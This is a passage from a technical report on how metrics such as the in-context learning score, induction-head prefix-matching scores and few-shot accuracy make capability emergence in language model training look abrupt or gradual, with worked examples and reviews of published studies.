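For the first, they replaced the 500th position with the 8,192nd, the last in the models' context window, and compared it with a range of earlier positions. The large models still had similar scores despite their different sizes. This check does not test whether the score rises abruptly during training.

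The second check does bear on abruptness. They plotted the slope of the loss with respect to the logarithm of position, for every position and checkpoint. The slope measures how much the loss falls when the context grows by a given percentage, and the score is the total of these falls between the two positions:

score = −∫ (d loss / d ln position) d ln position, from position 50 to position 500

Position 500 is ten times as far into the text as position 50, or about 3.3 doublings. A score of 0.4 nats therefore means that the loss falls by an average of 0.12 nats each time the context doubles in length, and a score of 0.15 means that it falls by 0.045. Before the phase change, the loss largely stopped improving at around the 50th token, but afterwards it continued to improve beyond that point. Another pair of later positions, such as the 100th and 400th, should therefore also produce a jump,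 though a smaller one.

The same plot suggests that the early position matters more than the late one. If the loss stopped improving around token 50, these models were already using the first few dozen tokens of context. A score that starts at the 50th token almost entirely excludes this use of early context.

Suppose the loss falls by 1 nat between the 5th and 50th tokens both just before the window and after it, while the drop between the 50th and 500th tokens grows from 0.15 to 0.4 nats. The usual score then rises from 0.15 to 0.4, so most of its growth since the start of training happened in the window. A score based on the 5th and 500th tokens rises from 1.15 to 1.4, so 82% of its growth came before the window. Both scores rise by 0.25 nats in the window, but the second has a much larger transition width because it passes 10% of its total change when the model first learns to use short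 contexts.

Either starting point is valid. The usual score measures the use of context beyond the first 50 tokens, and the evidence for a jump applies to that ability. The claim that in-context learning appears suddenly is broader, because in-context learning also includes the use of shorter contexts, such as predicting better after five words than after one.

Riechers and colleagues trained transformers on artificial sequences that illustrate an extreme case. In one type of sequence, a 1 never directly follows another 1, and only the preceding token helps predict the next. A perfect model of these sequences uses context at almost every step, but its loss is the same at the 50th and 500th positions, so its in-context learning score would be zero.

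### What the subtraction removes

Barez and colleagues present the score as a good example of a metric for a single ability. Each loss depends mostly on things other than long context, such as general knowledge of the language, and subtracting one loss from the other is meant to remove their effect. The subtraction also changes the shape of the curve, as an invented training run shows. The run's scores up to 50 billion tokens resemble those from the 2022 study, and its loss starts at that of a model that gives equal probability to each of the 65,536 tokens in that study's vocabulary.

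| Training tokens | Loss at 50th token | Loss at 500th token | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.10 | 11.10 | 0 |
| 2.5 billion | 3.90 | 3.75 | 0.15 |
| 5 billion | 3.70 | 3.30 | 0.40 |
| 50 billion | 3.20 | 2.80 | 0.40 |
| 100 billion | 3.00 | 2.70 | 0.30 |

Between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, the loss at the 500th token falls by 0.45 nats. This is only about 5% of its total fall over the run, so it would be easy to miss on a graph of the whole curve. Over the same interval, the score moves more than 60% of the way from zero to its highest value. Most of what the model learned earlier lowered the early and late losses equally, so it cancelled out when one was subtracted from the other. The subtraction therefore makes the change more prominent, even though it involves no threshold. But it cannot create a gap between the two losses. The late loss must have started to fall faster than the early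 loss, or the early loss must have risen.

Cancellation also hides later learning. Between 5 and 50 billion tokens, the early and late losses both fall by 0.5 nats, which means the model gives the correct tokens about 1.65 times as much probability as before, but the score does not change. Between 50 and 100 billion tokens, the early loss falls by 0.2 nats and the late loss by 0.1, so the score falls by a quarter even though the model has improved at both positions.

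The score can also rise because a model has got worse. When Olsson and colleagues disabled attention heads one at a time in small models, the score increased for most heads other than induction heads. Their explanation is that a model can predict some tokens either from general knowledge or by copying from the context. When damage to the model weakens its general knowledge, copying makes more of a difference, so the gap between early and late positions grows.

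Even the plateau depends on measuring the gap in nats. In the invented run, the score is 10.8% of the early loss at 5 billion tokens and 12.5% at 50 billion. A plot of this percentage would keep rising where the ordinary score is flat. Olsson and colleagues similarly note that a gain of 0.4 nats is arguably a greater achievement for larger models, because they start from a lower loss.

### Why the score levels off

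Olsson and colleagues caution that models may still be getting better at in-context learning after the phase change, even though the score is flat. The loss at the 50th token keeps falling during training, so the loss at the 500th token must also fall to keep the same gap between them. These later improvements are probably harder to find, and models may need new mechanisms to achieve them. They are therefore more confident that induction heads account for most in-context learning at the time of the jump than that they still do at the end of training.

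They found that large models predicted better than small ones at every position, but gained their whole advantage very early in the text, most of it within the first ten tokens. After that, models of all sizes reduced their loss by roughly the same amount. Small models even gained slightly more around the 100th token, perhaps because they were picking up information that large models had already extracted. Models therefore look similar only if the comparison starts after the opening of the text. A score that started at the first token would include the larger models' early advantage.

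The argument by Riechers and colleagues that training pushes the loss at each position down towards the uncertainty in the text itself helps to explain what a constant score requires. That uncertainty is the entropy at the position, and any loss above it is excess that further training could in principle remove. The score therefore has two parts:

score = (entropy at 50 − entropy at 500) + (excess at 50 − excess at 500)

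The first part depends only on the text, while the second depends on the model and shrinks to zero as the model approaches perfect prediction. If training succeeded completely, every model would therefore end with the same score on the same texts, however its score changed during training.

This does not explain why the models in the 2022 study all reached about 0.4 nats, because the small models had higher losses than the large ones throughout the text and so still had plenty of excess loss. For their scores to match, the small models' extra excess must have been about the same at both positions. The theory does not explain why that should happen, and Olsson and colleagues call the close balance a mystery.

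The score can also overshoot the value that the text alone would give. This happens when a model has more excess at the 50th token than at the 500th. Further training must eventually bring the score down, because the model has more room to improve at the earlier position. In that case, a falling score would be a sign of progress towards perfect prediction.

### A score that falls during training

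Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, found such a fall in practice. They wanted to know whether reusing parts of a network makes it rely more on context, and trained three models based on a 3-billion-parameter design:

- A **dense** model had 36 separate layers from the start.
- A **depth-grown** model started with four layers. At intervals, the researchers copied four of its middle layers and inserted the copies, until it also had 36. The copies then trained independently.
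- A **looped** model had 28 separate layers, but passed its input through a block of eight of them twice, for 36 layers of processing in total.

All three trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. Kapl and colleagues computed the score on 10,000 long documents from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They subtracted the average loss at positions 490 to 510 from the average loss at positions 40 to 60. They also tested few-shot performance on 19 tasks with ten worked examples per prompt, grading each answer by its overlap with the correct one.

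In all three models, the score declined over training while few-shot performance improved. Kapl and colleagues attribute the decline to predictions improving more at early positions than at later ones, as in the last row of the invented run. Their checkpoints were generally 2,000 steps (about 4.7 billion tokens) apart, too far to resolve the initial rise. The result therefore applies to training after a jump of the kind seen in 2022 and doesn't contradict the jump.

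One study found a plateau in the score and the other a decline, so a constant score is not a general rule. The studies used different architectures, training data and test documents, any of which could explain the different results. The 2026 models also switched to a mixture with more mathematics, code and synthetic reasoning for the last 15% of training, which may have affected their scores on web pages towards the end. Each design had only one training run, so the exact size of the differences between designs is uncertain. The score is still a poor measure of how well a model uses its prompt, since it moved in the opposite direction to few-shot performance in all three models.

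Comparing the finished models raises a similar problem. The depth-grown and looped models both had higher scores than the dense model, partly because they were worse at predicting early tokens. Their higher scores alone therefore don't show that they predicted better with a long context. The looped model still had a higher loss than the dense one at the end of its 4,096-token context. The depth-grown model was still behind at the 500th token, where the usual score stops, but it caught up at around the 1,000th and did better after that.

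An extreme case came from a smaller model, based on a 1.7-billion-parameter design, which Kapl and colleagues grew by a different copying method. After inserting new layers but before training the model further, they measured a score of about −0.72. This means its loss was about 0.72 nats higher at the later positions than at the earlier ones, so its predictions were worse where it had more context. A sudden change in the score can thus come from a sudden change to the network, in this case the researchers' insertion of new layers.

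### Reading the two losses separately

Cancellation also affects experiments that use the score to identify which parts of a model matter. Kapl and colleagues disabled either induction heads or function vector heads, which carry a representation of the task, by replacing their outputs with average values. Disabling induction heads reduced the score more in all three models, consistent with Yin and Steinhardt's earlier finding. Someone looking only at the score would conclude that induction heads matter more than function vector heads for predicting tokens late in a text.

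When the researchers disabled 9% of heads, losing function vector heads raised the loss early in the text, and the damage then largely levelled off. The damage from losing induction heads kept growing with position. Because the score compares the losses at the 50th and 500th tokens, it mainly reflects damage that grows between them, and damage that is similar at both mostly cancels out. In the dense model, losing induction heads reduced the score more, but losing function vector heads was still more harmful for predicting later tokens.

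Kapl and colleagues warn that a change in the score can come from either the early or the late positions, so it need not mean better predictions at the late ones. They therefore also plot the early and late losses separately. These curves would show whether the score jumped because the late loss suddenly fell faster or because the early loss got worse. After the jump, the curves would distinguish a model that has stopped learning from one that is improving equally at both positions. They take no extra computation, because calculating the score already requires both losses.

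Even these curves are averages over thousands of tokens. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) reports that the loss on an individual token often drops within a short stretch of training, and that the timing varies widely between tokens. The average loss at the 500th position could therefore fall smoothly even if the model learned to predict individual tokens there suddenly.

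## Prefix-matching scores of attention heads

The in-context learning score uses only a model's predictions, so it doesn't show which parts of the network changed when the score jumped. To find induction heads, researchers measure attention directly. They show the model a sequence of random tokens twice in a row. At each token in the second copy, they record how much attention each head gives to the token that followed the same token in the first copy. The average is the head's prefix-matching score, also called its induction score. This score is continuous but strongly nonlinear. Each head has its own score, so researchers must also choose how to summarise the scores for the whole model.

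### Computing the score

Suppose the random tokens are "lamp", "seven" and "of", so the prompt reads "lamp seven of lamp seven of". At the second "lamp", an induction head should attend to the first "seven". With N random tokens, the target for position t in the second copy is position t − N + 1, and the score is

score = (1 / (N − 1)) × Σ a(t, t − N + 1), for t from N + 1 to 2N − 1

Here a(t, j) is the share of attention from position t that the head gives to position j. A perfect induction head scores 1. This version leaves out the last token, whose target is the start of the second copy. Aoyama and colleagues include it and divide by N, which makes almost no difference when N is 50.

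The tokens are random because other heads could score well on ordinary text. Olsson and colleagues give the example of a head that attends to any earlier word that could plausibly come next, whether or not that word followed the current one earlier in the text.

Sequence length varies between studies. *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (2026) uses 50 tokens and averages over 40 sequences, while *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses 1,000 common tokens. The score a head gets by chance is lower in longer sequences. A head that spreads its attention evenly scores about 1.4% with 50 tokens and 0.07% with 1,000. In very short contexts, a head can score misleadingly high by chance. Aoyama and colleagues simulated random attention and found that a head needs a score of 0.72 to stand out from chance in a model with a four-token context, but only 0.16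 with a 16-token context.

Some studies repeat the sequence more than twice. Olsson and colleagues showed 25 tokens four times, and *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) did the same with 50. A token in the fourth copy then has three correct targets. If the score were an average over individual targets, no head could score above 0.5, because each token's attention weights sum to 1. The two papers report scores of up to 0.94 and 0.98, so the researchers presumably summed each token's attention over its targets.

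An induction head must also copy the token it attends to, so Olsson and colleagues compute a separate copying score, ranging from −1 to 1. It compares how much a head raises the model's output for the attended token with how much it raises the output for other tokens in the sequence. The two scores can differ widely, as with a head that helps with translation in their 13-billion-parameter model, which scored 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* omits the copying score on the grounds that many irrelevant heads also copy, whereas a high prefix-matching score is specific to induction heads.

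### How the softmax creates a wait

The match between query and key gives each position a raw attention score. The softmax function then exponentiates these scores and divides each by their total. If the correct position leads n others by m, and the others are level with one another, its share is

share = e^m / (e^m + n)

With 99 other positions, the share is 1% at a lead of zero, 10% at 2.4, 50% at 4.6 and 90% at 6.8. If the lead grows steadily, the share therefore stays low at first and then rises quickly.

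This is the same S-shaped curve as in the earlier log-odds example, because a model also uses a softmax to turn its outputs into token probabilities. Rearranging the formula gives

ln(share / (1 − share)) = m − ln n

Suppose the lead grows evenly from 0 to 10 over 2,000 steps and then stops. Its transition width is 1,600 steps and its relative width is 1.6. The attention share passes 10% of its total change at about step 500, 50% at 920 and 90% at 1,350, so its width is about 850 steps and its relative width is 0.93. The softmax nearly halves the width without changing the pace of learning.

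A longer test sequence makes the rise look even sharper. The lead needed for a 50% share is ln n, which increases with the number of competing positions n, but raising the share from 10% to 90% always takes an increase of 4.4 in the lead. If the lead grows steadily, the rise therefore comes later but takes just as long. With 1,500 competitors, about the average in a test that shows 1,000 tokens twice, its relative width is only 0.6.

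The rearranged formula can also be used to estimate the lead from a published score. The invented head from the start of this report scored 0.02 at first, 0.10 at step 900, 0.42 at step 1,200 and 0.74 at step 1,500. Its lead grew by about 0.19 per 100 steps up to step 900, then by 0.62 and 0.46 per 100 steps in the next two intervals. The softmax would explain part of the slow early rise in the score, but the lead also grew faster after step 900. Such estimates are rough because a score averages over many positions. A head that puts all its attention on the target at half the positions and none at the rest scores 0.5, as does a head that puts half its attention on the target at every position.

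The lead should speed up because it depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, whose own attention also passes through a softmax. *What Survives the Reset* reported a drop from 0.70 to 0.01 after removing such heads. With 99 competitors, that would mean the lead fell from 5.4 to zero.

### Summarising many heads

In a hypothetical model with 100 heads, four become induction heads. Each one's prefix-matching score rises linearly from 0.01 to 0.90 over 1,000 steps. The first rise starts at step 1,000, and each later one starts when the previous one ends. The other 96 heads stay at 0.01.

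| Summary | Step 1,000 | Step 2,000 | Step 3,000 | Step 4,000 | Step 5,000 | Width in steps | Relative width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best head | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 800 | 0.53 |
| Mean of top 2% | 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1,600 | 0.80 |
| Mean of all heads | 0.010 | 0.019 | 0.028 | 0.037 | 0.046 | 3,200 | 1.07 |
| Heads above 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3,000 | 1.18 |

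The width varies by a factor of four, although all four rows describe the same run. The best head's score shows only when the first induction head forms. The mean of all heads rises steadily for 4,000 steps, but it would look almost flat on an axis from 0 to 1 because the 96 other heads dilute it. A graph with one line per head avoids these problems and would show four steep rises at different times.

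Counting heads above a cutoff turns the score into a thresholded metric. In the example, the count would be zero throughout with a cutoff of 0.95. Published cutoffs vary widely. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* reports that about 3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B score 0.3 or more, while *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) counts heads above 0.8.

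Averaging across heads can also hide changes that cancel out. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* compared heads' scores after an intervention on the training of Pythia models. Most heads in the 14-million-parameter model moved in the same direction, but in the 160-million-parameter model, some weakened considerably while others grew stronger.

If several heads' scores all rise, their sum never rises more steeply, relative to its total change, than the steepest individual score. Yet Barez and colleagues describe small controlled experiments in which many heads develop gradually but together produce a sharp change in behaviour. If the heads' contributions add up, the sharpening must happen after the addition, for example in the softmax that produces the model's predictions.

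### The rise in real training runs

Olsson and colleagues plotted the prefix-matching score of each head separately, and the induction heads' scores rise abruptly when the in-context learning score jumps. The small models have some 40 checkpoints between 1 and 3 billion tokens, so sparse sampling cannot explain the abrupt rise in those models. For the larger models, the graphs show only 100 heads, sampled to favour those with high scores.

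The softmax could account for a good part of both the wait and the abrupt rise, but the lead probably also grew faster as training went on. A lead that grew steadily from the start of training would give a relative width of about 1 on a test of this length. If the usual window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens marked the 10% and 90% points of the rise, the relative width would be about 0.67. This comparison is crude because that window comes from the in-context learning score, and single heads may have risen faster within it.

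Aoyama and colleagues tracked the highest prefix-matching score of any head in each model. The curve of this score was flatter in models trained on shorter contexts, and with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, no head scored above chance. Larger batches led to lower scores at the end of training.

They also fitted a separate formula for the onset of each of their four measures. For batches of 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formulas put the onset at about 1,350 steps for the prefix-matching score and 1,450 for a measure of copying. The average rank of the correct token starts to improve at about 1,240 steps, but accuracy doesn't start to improve until about 2,680. So a head can attend to the right place well before the model's top prediction is correct.

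In the ordinary model that *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* examined, the prefix-matching scores of 12 of 128 heads spiked above 0.8 early in training and then declined. Someone who looked only at the finished model could miss heads that had matched prefixes strongly earlier.

### Measures based on the weights

If the softmax causes part of the delay, a measure computed from the weights might show progress earlier. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) found such progress in a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters, as reported in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. They computed composition scores, which measure how much a later head reads from the part of the model's internal representation that an earlier head writes to.

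The heads that would later form the induction circuit began to compose between steps 900 and 6,500. The previous-token heads' attention scores rose between steps 6,500 and 17,000. The induction heads' prefix-matching scores rose between steps 8,500 and 17,000, and in-context learning improved over the same period. Hoogland and colleagues conclude that the foundations of the circuit formed before attention patterns or outputs measurably changed.

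That wording is a little strong, because they also report that previous-token attention rose slightly in some first-layer heads during the earlier stage, while the model learned common short phrases. The order of events still supports the idea that preparation for the circuit was under way while the prefix-matching score was flat. It does not show that composition grew evenly, because the step ranges mark whole stages of training, not how long the transitions took.

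Olsson and colleagues also measured the trace of the QK eigenvalues. For each head, they took the weights that determine how strongly the head matches the current token against information copied forward by earlier heads. They weighted each earlier head by how consistently it attends to the previous token, then summed the eigenvalues of the combined matrix. A large positive sum means the head tends to attend to positions where the preceding token is the same as the current one.

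This trace correlates well with the prefix-matching score in small models without MLPs, but the paper doesn't compare when the two begin to rise. The trace still depends partly on the softmax, because its weighting uses the earlier heads' attention on real text. But it has no ceiling, so it can show changes that barely affect the attention score. With 99 competitors, for example, a fall in the lead from 10 to 9 would lower the attention share only from 99.6% to 98.8%. The trace bent visibly when Olsson and colleagues reduced weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights during training.

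Weight-based measures assume a particular mechanism. The trace detects heads that match through their keys, but Olsson and colleagues saw signs in GPT-2 of induction heads that work differently. In these, an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head then attends to the position after it. The prefix-matching score can detect both kinds because it measures only where a head attends.

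A more general approach estimates each head's complexity from how the loss responds to small changes in the head's weights. Barez and colleagues note that this does not require researchers to decide in advance what type of head to look for, but it takes a lot of computation, and researchers have so far demonstrated it only in toy models.

### Limits of the test

Random text isolates the matching rule, but a score on it does not measure how much a head contributes to predicting ordinary text. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) tested a model that handles both speech and text, and found that broadly the same heads matched prefixes in random sequences of either type of token, but with different strengths. Olsson and colleagues also warn that some heads that match prefixes in real text score unusually low if the test sequence lacks a start token.

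A high score doesn't guarantee copying. In their models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that matched prefixes but lowered the probability of the token they attended to. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* found the same behaviour in two of the ten highest-scoring heads of an ordinary model, and in six of the top ten in a variant whose training discouraged copying. Aoyama and colleagues found the opposite mismatch, low matching scores alongside strong copying, in some models trained on artificial, highly repetitive sequences. They could not explain it.

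A head's prefix-matching score can fall because the head has taken on a different role. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function vector heads start out as induction heads, so a loss of prefix matching may accompany a gain in few-shot ability.

A sharp rise in the score shows when a matching circuit forms, not when in-context learning as a whole emerges. The variants in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* had only one head with a score above 0.8, and their prefix matching did not rise abruptly as the ordinary model's did. They still learned in-context tasks whose answers they could not simply copy from the prompt.

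## Few-shot accuracy and exact match across checkpoints

The in-context learning score and the prefix-matching score are both continuous, and both jump early in training. When Yin and Steinhardt measured induction and few-shot accuracy at the same checkpoints, induction rose sharply but accuracy rose gradually, even though accuracy is a thresholded metric and might be expected to jump at least as sharply. The difference is partly due to how researchers compute accuracy.

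### Scoring a checkpoint

To test a checkpoint, researchers mark the model's answer to each few-shot prompt 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and average the marks over m prompts:

accuracy = (1 / m) × Σ (1 if the answer is right, 0 otherwise)

They then test the next checkpoint in the same way. Several choices made before the first test affect the shape of the resulting curve.

Researchers can measure few-shot accuracy by having the model write its own answer or by comparing the probabilities it gives to a list of possible answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that comparing probabilities is more common during pretraining, because models at that stage lack the question-and-answer format that exact match needs. If the model writes its own answer, it can be marked wrong for a formatting error even when it knows the answer. For example, *Convergent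 Emergence of In-Context Learning Across Modalities* (2026) counts any badly formatted output from its language model as wrong. If accuracy stays at zero until late in training, the delay may partly reflect when the model learned the format.

Exact match also depends on answer length. The textbook gives the example of a calculus question whose answer is either the letter A or "The Mean Value Theorem". The full phrase has several tokens, so by the p^L calculation exact match on it will rise later than accuracy on any one of them. Scoring only the first token would avoid the delay, but here that token is "The", which fits almost any theorem. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* uses a rule between these two. The model generates eight tokens, and the answer counts as right if they begin with the target word followed by a space, comma or other separator.

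Exact match also has a continuous counterpart. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) uses the largest loss on any token of the correct answer, since one wrong token makes the whole answer wrong. If that loss is below 0.69 nats, every correct token has a probability above one half, so a model that always picks the most probable token will get the whole answer right. The paper applied this score to models trained on addition from different random seeds. Their results formed separate clusters under both exact match and the continuous score, so the exact-match threshold alone did not create the clusters.

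### What counts as chance

Guessing on a question with four options gives 25% accuracy. When the model writes its own answer, the accuracy it can get by guessing depends on what it has already learned. A model that might write anything scores about zero, but one that has learned to repeat a label from the prompt can score much higher.

One task in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* asks which instrument a musician plays, and has only four different answers. An ordinary 1-billion-parameter model got 23.9% right, but 0.0% when the researchers left out every example that had the right answer. Repeating a random label from an ordinary prompt would score about 25%, or more if some labels are more common than others. A rise from zero to 24% on this task would therefore show only that the model had learned to repeat labels.

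Researchers use different baselines to check whether a model is doing more than repeating labels. Yin and Steinhardt compare accuracy with randomly chosen outputs from the task. *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* (2025) uses a "mode baseline", which always gives the most common answer in the prompt. *Convergent Emergence of In-Context Learning Across Modalities* repeats each test with the examples' inputs and outputs wrongly paired. This is the most direct check, because a model that only repeats labels should do about equally well either way.

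The number of worked examples also affects the curve. The genomic study tested language models and DNA models with 1 to 128 examples. Average accuracy rose with the logarithm of the number of examples, though the smaller language models performed poorly with 4 to 16. The curve for ten-example prompts could therefore start to rise at a different checkpoint from the one for one-example prompts.

The number of test items determines how small a change researchers can detect. With 100 prompts and a true accuracy of 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points. With 30 prompts it is 9 points, and with the 14,042 questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, it is about 0.4 points.

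Most tasks require more than in-context learning. A model can infer from the examples that it should name a capital city but still not know the capital of Egypt. *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) makes this objection to MMLU and instead uses ICLEval, a benchmark of 12 tasks that replaces facts with meaningless strings, so that only the prompt can supply the answer. ICLEval's longest prompts have 2,100 tokens, slightly more than the 2,048-token context of models such as Pythia.

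### Function-vector heads

Function-vector heads carry a compact representation of a task, such as "give the capital of this country". If researchers add this representation, the function vector, to the model's internal activity on a prompt without useful examples, the model tends to perform the task anyway. Yin and Steinhardt gave each head a function-vector score, in three steps:

1. They ran the model on normal prompts for a task, each with ten examples, and averaged the head's output.
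2. They made corrupted prompts by shuffling the examples' answers, so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task.
3. They ran the model on the corrupted prompts with the head's output replaced by the average from step 1, and measured how much this strengthened the model's prediction of the right answer.

They counted the 2% of heads with the highest scores as function-vector heads, and the 2% with the highest prefix-matching scores as induction heads. They studied 12 models: seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2, and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The 45 tasks included translation, antonyms, capitals and picking the animal out of a list. They used 26 to find function-vector heads and the other 19 to test accuracy, with 100 prompts each, so that they did not select heads on the tasks used for testing.

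Induction heads and function-vector heads are largely separate. Seven of the 12 models had no head in both groups, and the overlap in the others was 5–15%. The two scores are related, though. In most models, the typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than about 90–95% of all heads, and the typical induction head ranked similarly high on function-vector score.

This correlation makes it harder to find out what each kind of head does. Yin and Steinhardt disabled between 1% and 20% of heads. Disabling induction heads reduced accuracy more than disabling random heads, but less than disabling function-vector heads. However, many of the disabled heads scored highly on both measures. When the top function-vector heads were spared, disabling induction heads in the larger models reduced accuracy little more than disabling random heads. Disabling function-vector heads still reduced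 accuracy substantially when the top induction heads were spared.

In all but the smaller models, the in-context learning score depends more on induction heads, so a jump in that score is weak evidence of a jump in few-shot accuracy. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds of head had similar effects on accuracy, which may help explain why earlier work on small models gave induction heads more credit.

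### Accuracy over the course of training

Yin and Steinhardt then tested eight checkpoints of each of the seven Pythia models and found the same order of events in every model.

| Measure | Kind of metric | Starts to rise | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction score, mean of top 2% of heads | Continuous | Around step 1,000 | Sharp rise, then level or slightly falling |
| Few-shot accuracy | Thresholded | Around step 1,000 | Gradual rise throughout training |
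| Function-vector score, mean of top 2% of heads | Continuous | Around step 16,000 | Gradual rise to the end |

The runs lasted 143,000 steps, or about 300 billion tokens, so induction heads appeared at around 2 billion tokens and function-vector scores began to climb at around 34 billion. Eight checkpoints are too few to measure how quickly the induction score rose, but they show that accuracy kept improving long after it had levelled off.

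Across the checkpoints, induction heads also turned into function-vector heads. Their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose, and no head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a stepping stone to the more powerful function-vector mechanism, though they acknowledge that some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. They also consider that function-vector heads may combine induction with another mechanism, and that their induction scores may fall only because their attention becomes more varied. They find this harder to reconcile with the damage caused by disabling function-vector heads that show little induction. Both explanations are conjectures, and testing the first would require preventing or removing induction heads during training.

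### Why the thresholded metric looks gradual

In these runs, a continuous metric jumped while a thresholded one rose slowly. The function-vector score is also continuous but rose slowly, so whether a metric has a threshold doesn't determine the shape of its curve. Induction doesn't always rise sharply either, since Xu describes a gradual rise in 1-billion-parameter models trained on a different text dataset.

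Yin and Steinhardt's curve averages accuracy over 1,900 prompts from 19 tasks. Even if each prompt switches from wrong to right at a single checkpoint, the average rises gradually when different prompts switch at different times.

Yin and Steinhardt attribute the first rise in accuracy to induction heads and later improvement to function-vector heads, which would explain why some prompts switch so late. The model's growing knowledge is another possible cause. A checkpoint that has learned more capitals or French words will score higher on those tasks even if it uses the examples no better than before. Growing knowledge could even raise the function-vector score, because a head that signals "name the capital" can strengthen the right answer only if the model knows it.

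Accuracy began to improve around step 1,000, well before function-vector scores began to rise, so function-vector heads are unlikely to explain the early gains. The data are not enough to determine whether any later gains, after step 16,000, came from new mechanisms or new knowledge. Experiments that disabled heads show that the finished models rely on function-vector heads, but Yin and Steinhardt did not repeat them at earlier checkpoints to test whether the gains between checkpoints depended on those heads. Their training curves also average accuracy across all tasks, which hides any jumps on single tasks.

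Mechanisms that form later in training may also develop suddenly. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) counted retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in a long text, at 45 checkpoints of an OLMo-2 model. The count stayed at about 100 for the first 2 trillion tokens, then rose to between 300 and 449. This may exaggerate how suddenly the heads developed, because the count is a thresholded metric and the data come from a single run. But if such heads matter for a task, accuracy on it could jump long after the early phase change.

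### Training with copying suppressed

The early rise in accuracy coincides with induction, but the timing does not show that induction causes the rise, or that the rise reflects anything more than copying labels. Kerem Şahin and colleagues tested this in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* by changing the training. They studied "abstractive" tasks, in which the model must produce the answer rather than copy it from the question. For example, given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt", the model should answer "Cairo".

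Two 1-billion-parameter models were trained on the same 41.7 billion tokens with Pythia's settings. One used the normal loss, and the other left a token out of the loss whenever that token and the one before it had already occurred as a pair in the context. For example, if "Mrs Dursley" had appeared before, the loss excluded "Dursley" after a later "Mrs". This removed 31.7% of tokens from the loss and most of the training signal for forming induction heads.

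The change greatly reduced copying. At step 5,000, the ordinary model completed repeated random sequences correctly 93.7% of the time, compared with 13.3% for the modified model. A control model trained with the same number of tokens left out at random scored 93.5%, so the drop came from which tokens were left out rather than from the smaller amount of training signal.

They tested 34 abstractive tasks every 100 steps, with five worked examples per prompt. In one version of the test they chose examples freely. In the other, which they call target-excluded, no example had the same answer as the question. The final accuracies, in percent, were:

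| Tasks | Ordinary model | Ordinary, target excluded | Copying suppressed | Suppressed, target excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation (8) | 4.3 | 4.3 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| Linguistic (4) | 30.3 | 30.3 | 39.8 | 39.9 |
| Knowledge (11) | 18.1 | 12.4 | 18.8 | 21.4 |
| Letters and word length (8) | 28.6 | 25.7 | 27.3 | 31.7 |
| Whole passages (3) | 39.2 | 4.7 | 9.4 | 18.1 |
| All 34 | 20.6 | 15.1 | 19.5 | 22.1 |

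With freely chosen examples, the two models did about equally well overall. Excluding examples that contained the target answer reduced the ordinary model's average by a quarter, so part of its score had come from repeating labels. But the exclusion also penalises copying. In a sentiment task with two labels, it leaves only examples with the wrong label, which mislead a model inclined to copy. The ordinary model's accuracy on that task fell from 64.6% to 2.7%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so the result reflects a misleading prompt as much as a missing ability. The exclusion makes almost no difference to the translation and linguistic tasks, so they give a cleaner comparison, and the model with suppressed copying did better on both.

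Target-excluded accuracy began to rise at similar times in both models. In two further pairs of runs, the ordinary models' in-context learning score peaked at 0.45 nats at step 1,600, while the modified models' score stayed near zero until step 1,800 and then fell. Target-excluded accuracy stayed below 3% until step 3,000 in both kinds of model, then rose. So few-shot learning on these tasks did not require the jump in the in-context learning score, and the jump did not indicate that few-shot learning had begun.

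Şahin and colleagues also recalculated the in-context learning score with the same formula and checkpoints, but using only texts in which copying could not predict either the 50th or the 500th token. On these texts, the ordinary model's score did not jump, and it did not differ significantly from the modified model's. This shows that the original jump came from tokens that a model can predict by copying, and that it reflects a real but narrow change, in which the model learns to copy.

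The experiment does not show that few-shot learning can work without any induction heads, because the modified model could still do some prefix matching and copying. Average accuracy was also low, and accuracy on several translation tasks stayed close to zero throughout. A pair of 2.8-billion-parameter models gave similar results. The ordinary model scored 18.4% and the modified one 30.3% when the target was excluded.

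### Rescoring MMLU and C-Eval

These training curves don't show what would happen to few-shot accuracy under a continuous metric. Du and colleagues tested this on much larger training runs, using models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese. They saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens and tested each one on 12 benchmarks. They plotted the results against pretraining loss, the average loss on the training text, instead of time.

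Performance improved steadily from the start on eight benchmarks. The other four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On these, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to climb. The improvement began at about the same loss for all three model sizes.

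To find out whether accuracy had created the turning point, the researchers rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. One was the probability of the right option. The other was the Brier score, in a version that adds up the squared errors for all the options:

Brier score = average over questions of Σ (y − p)², summed over the options

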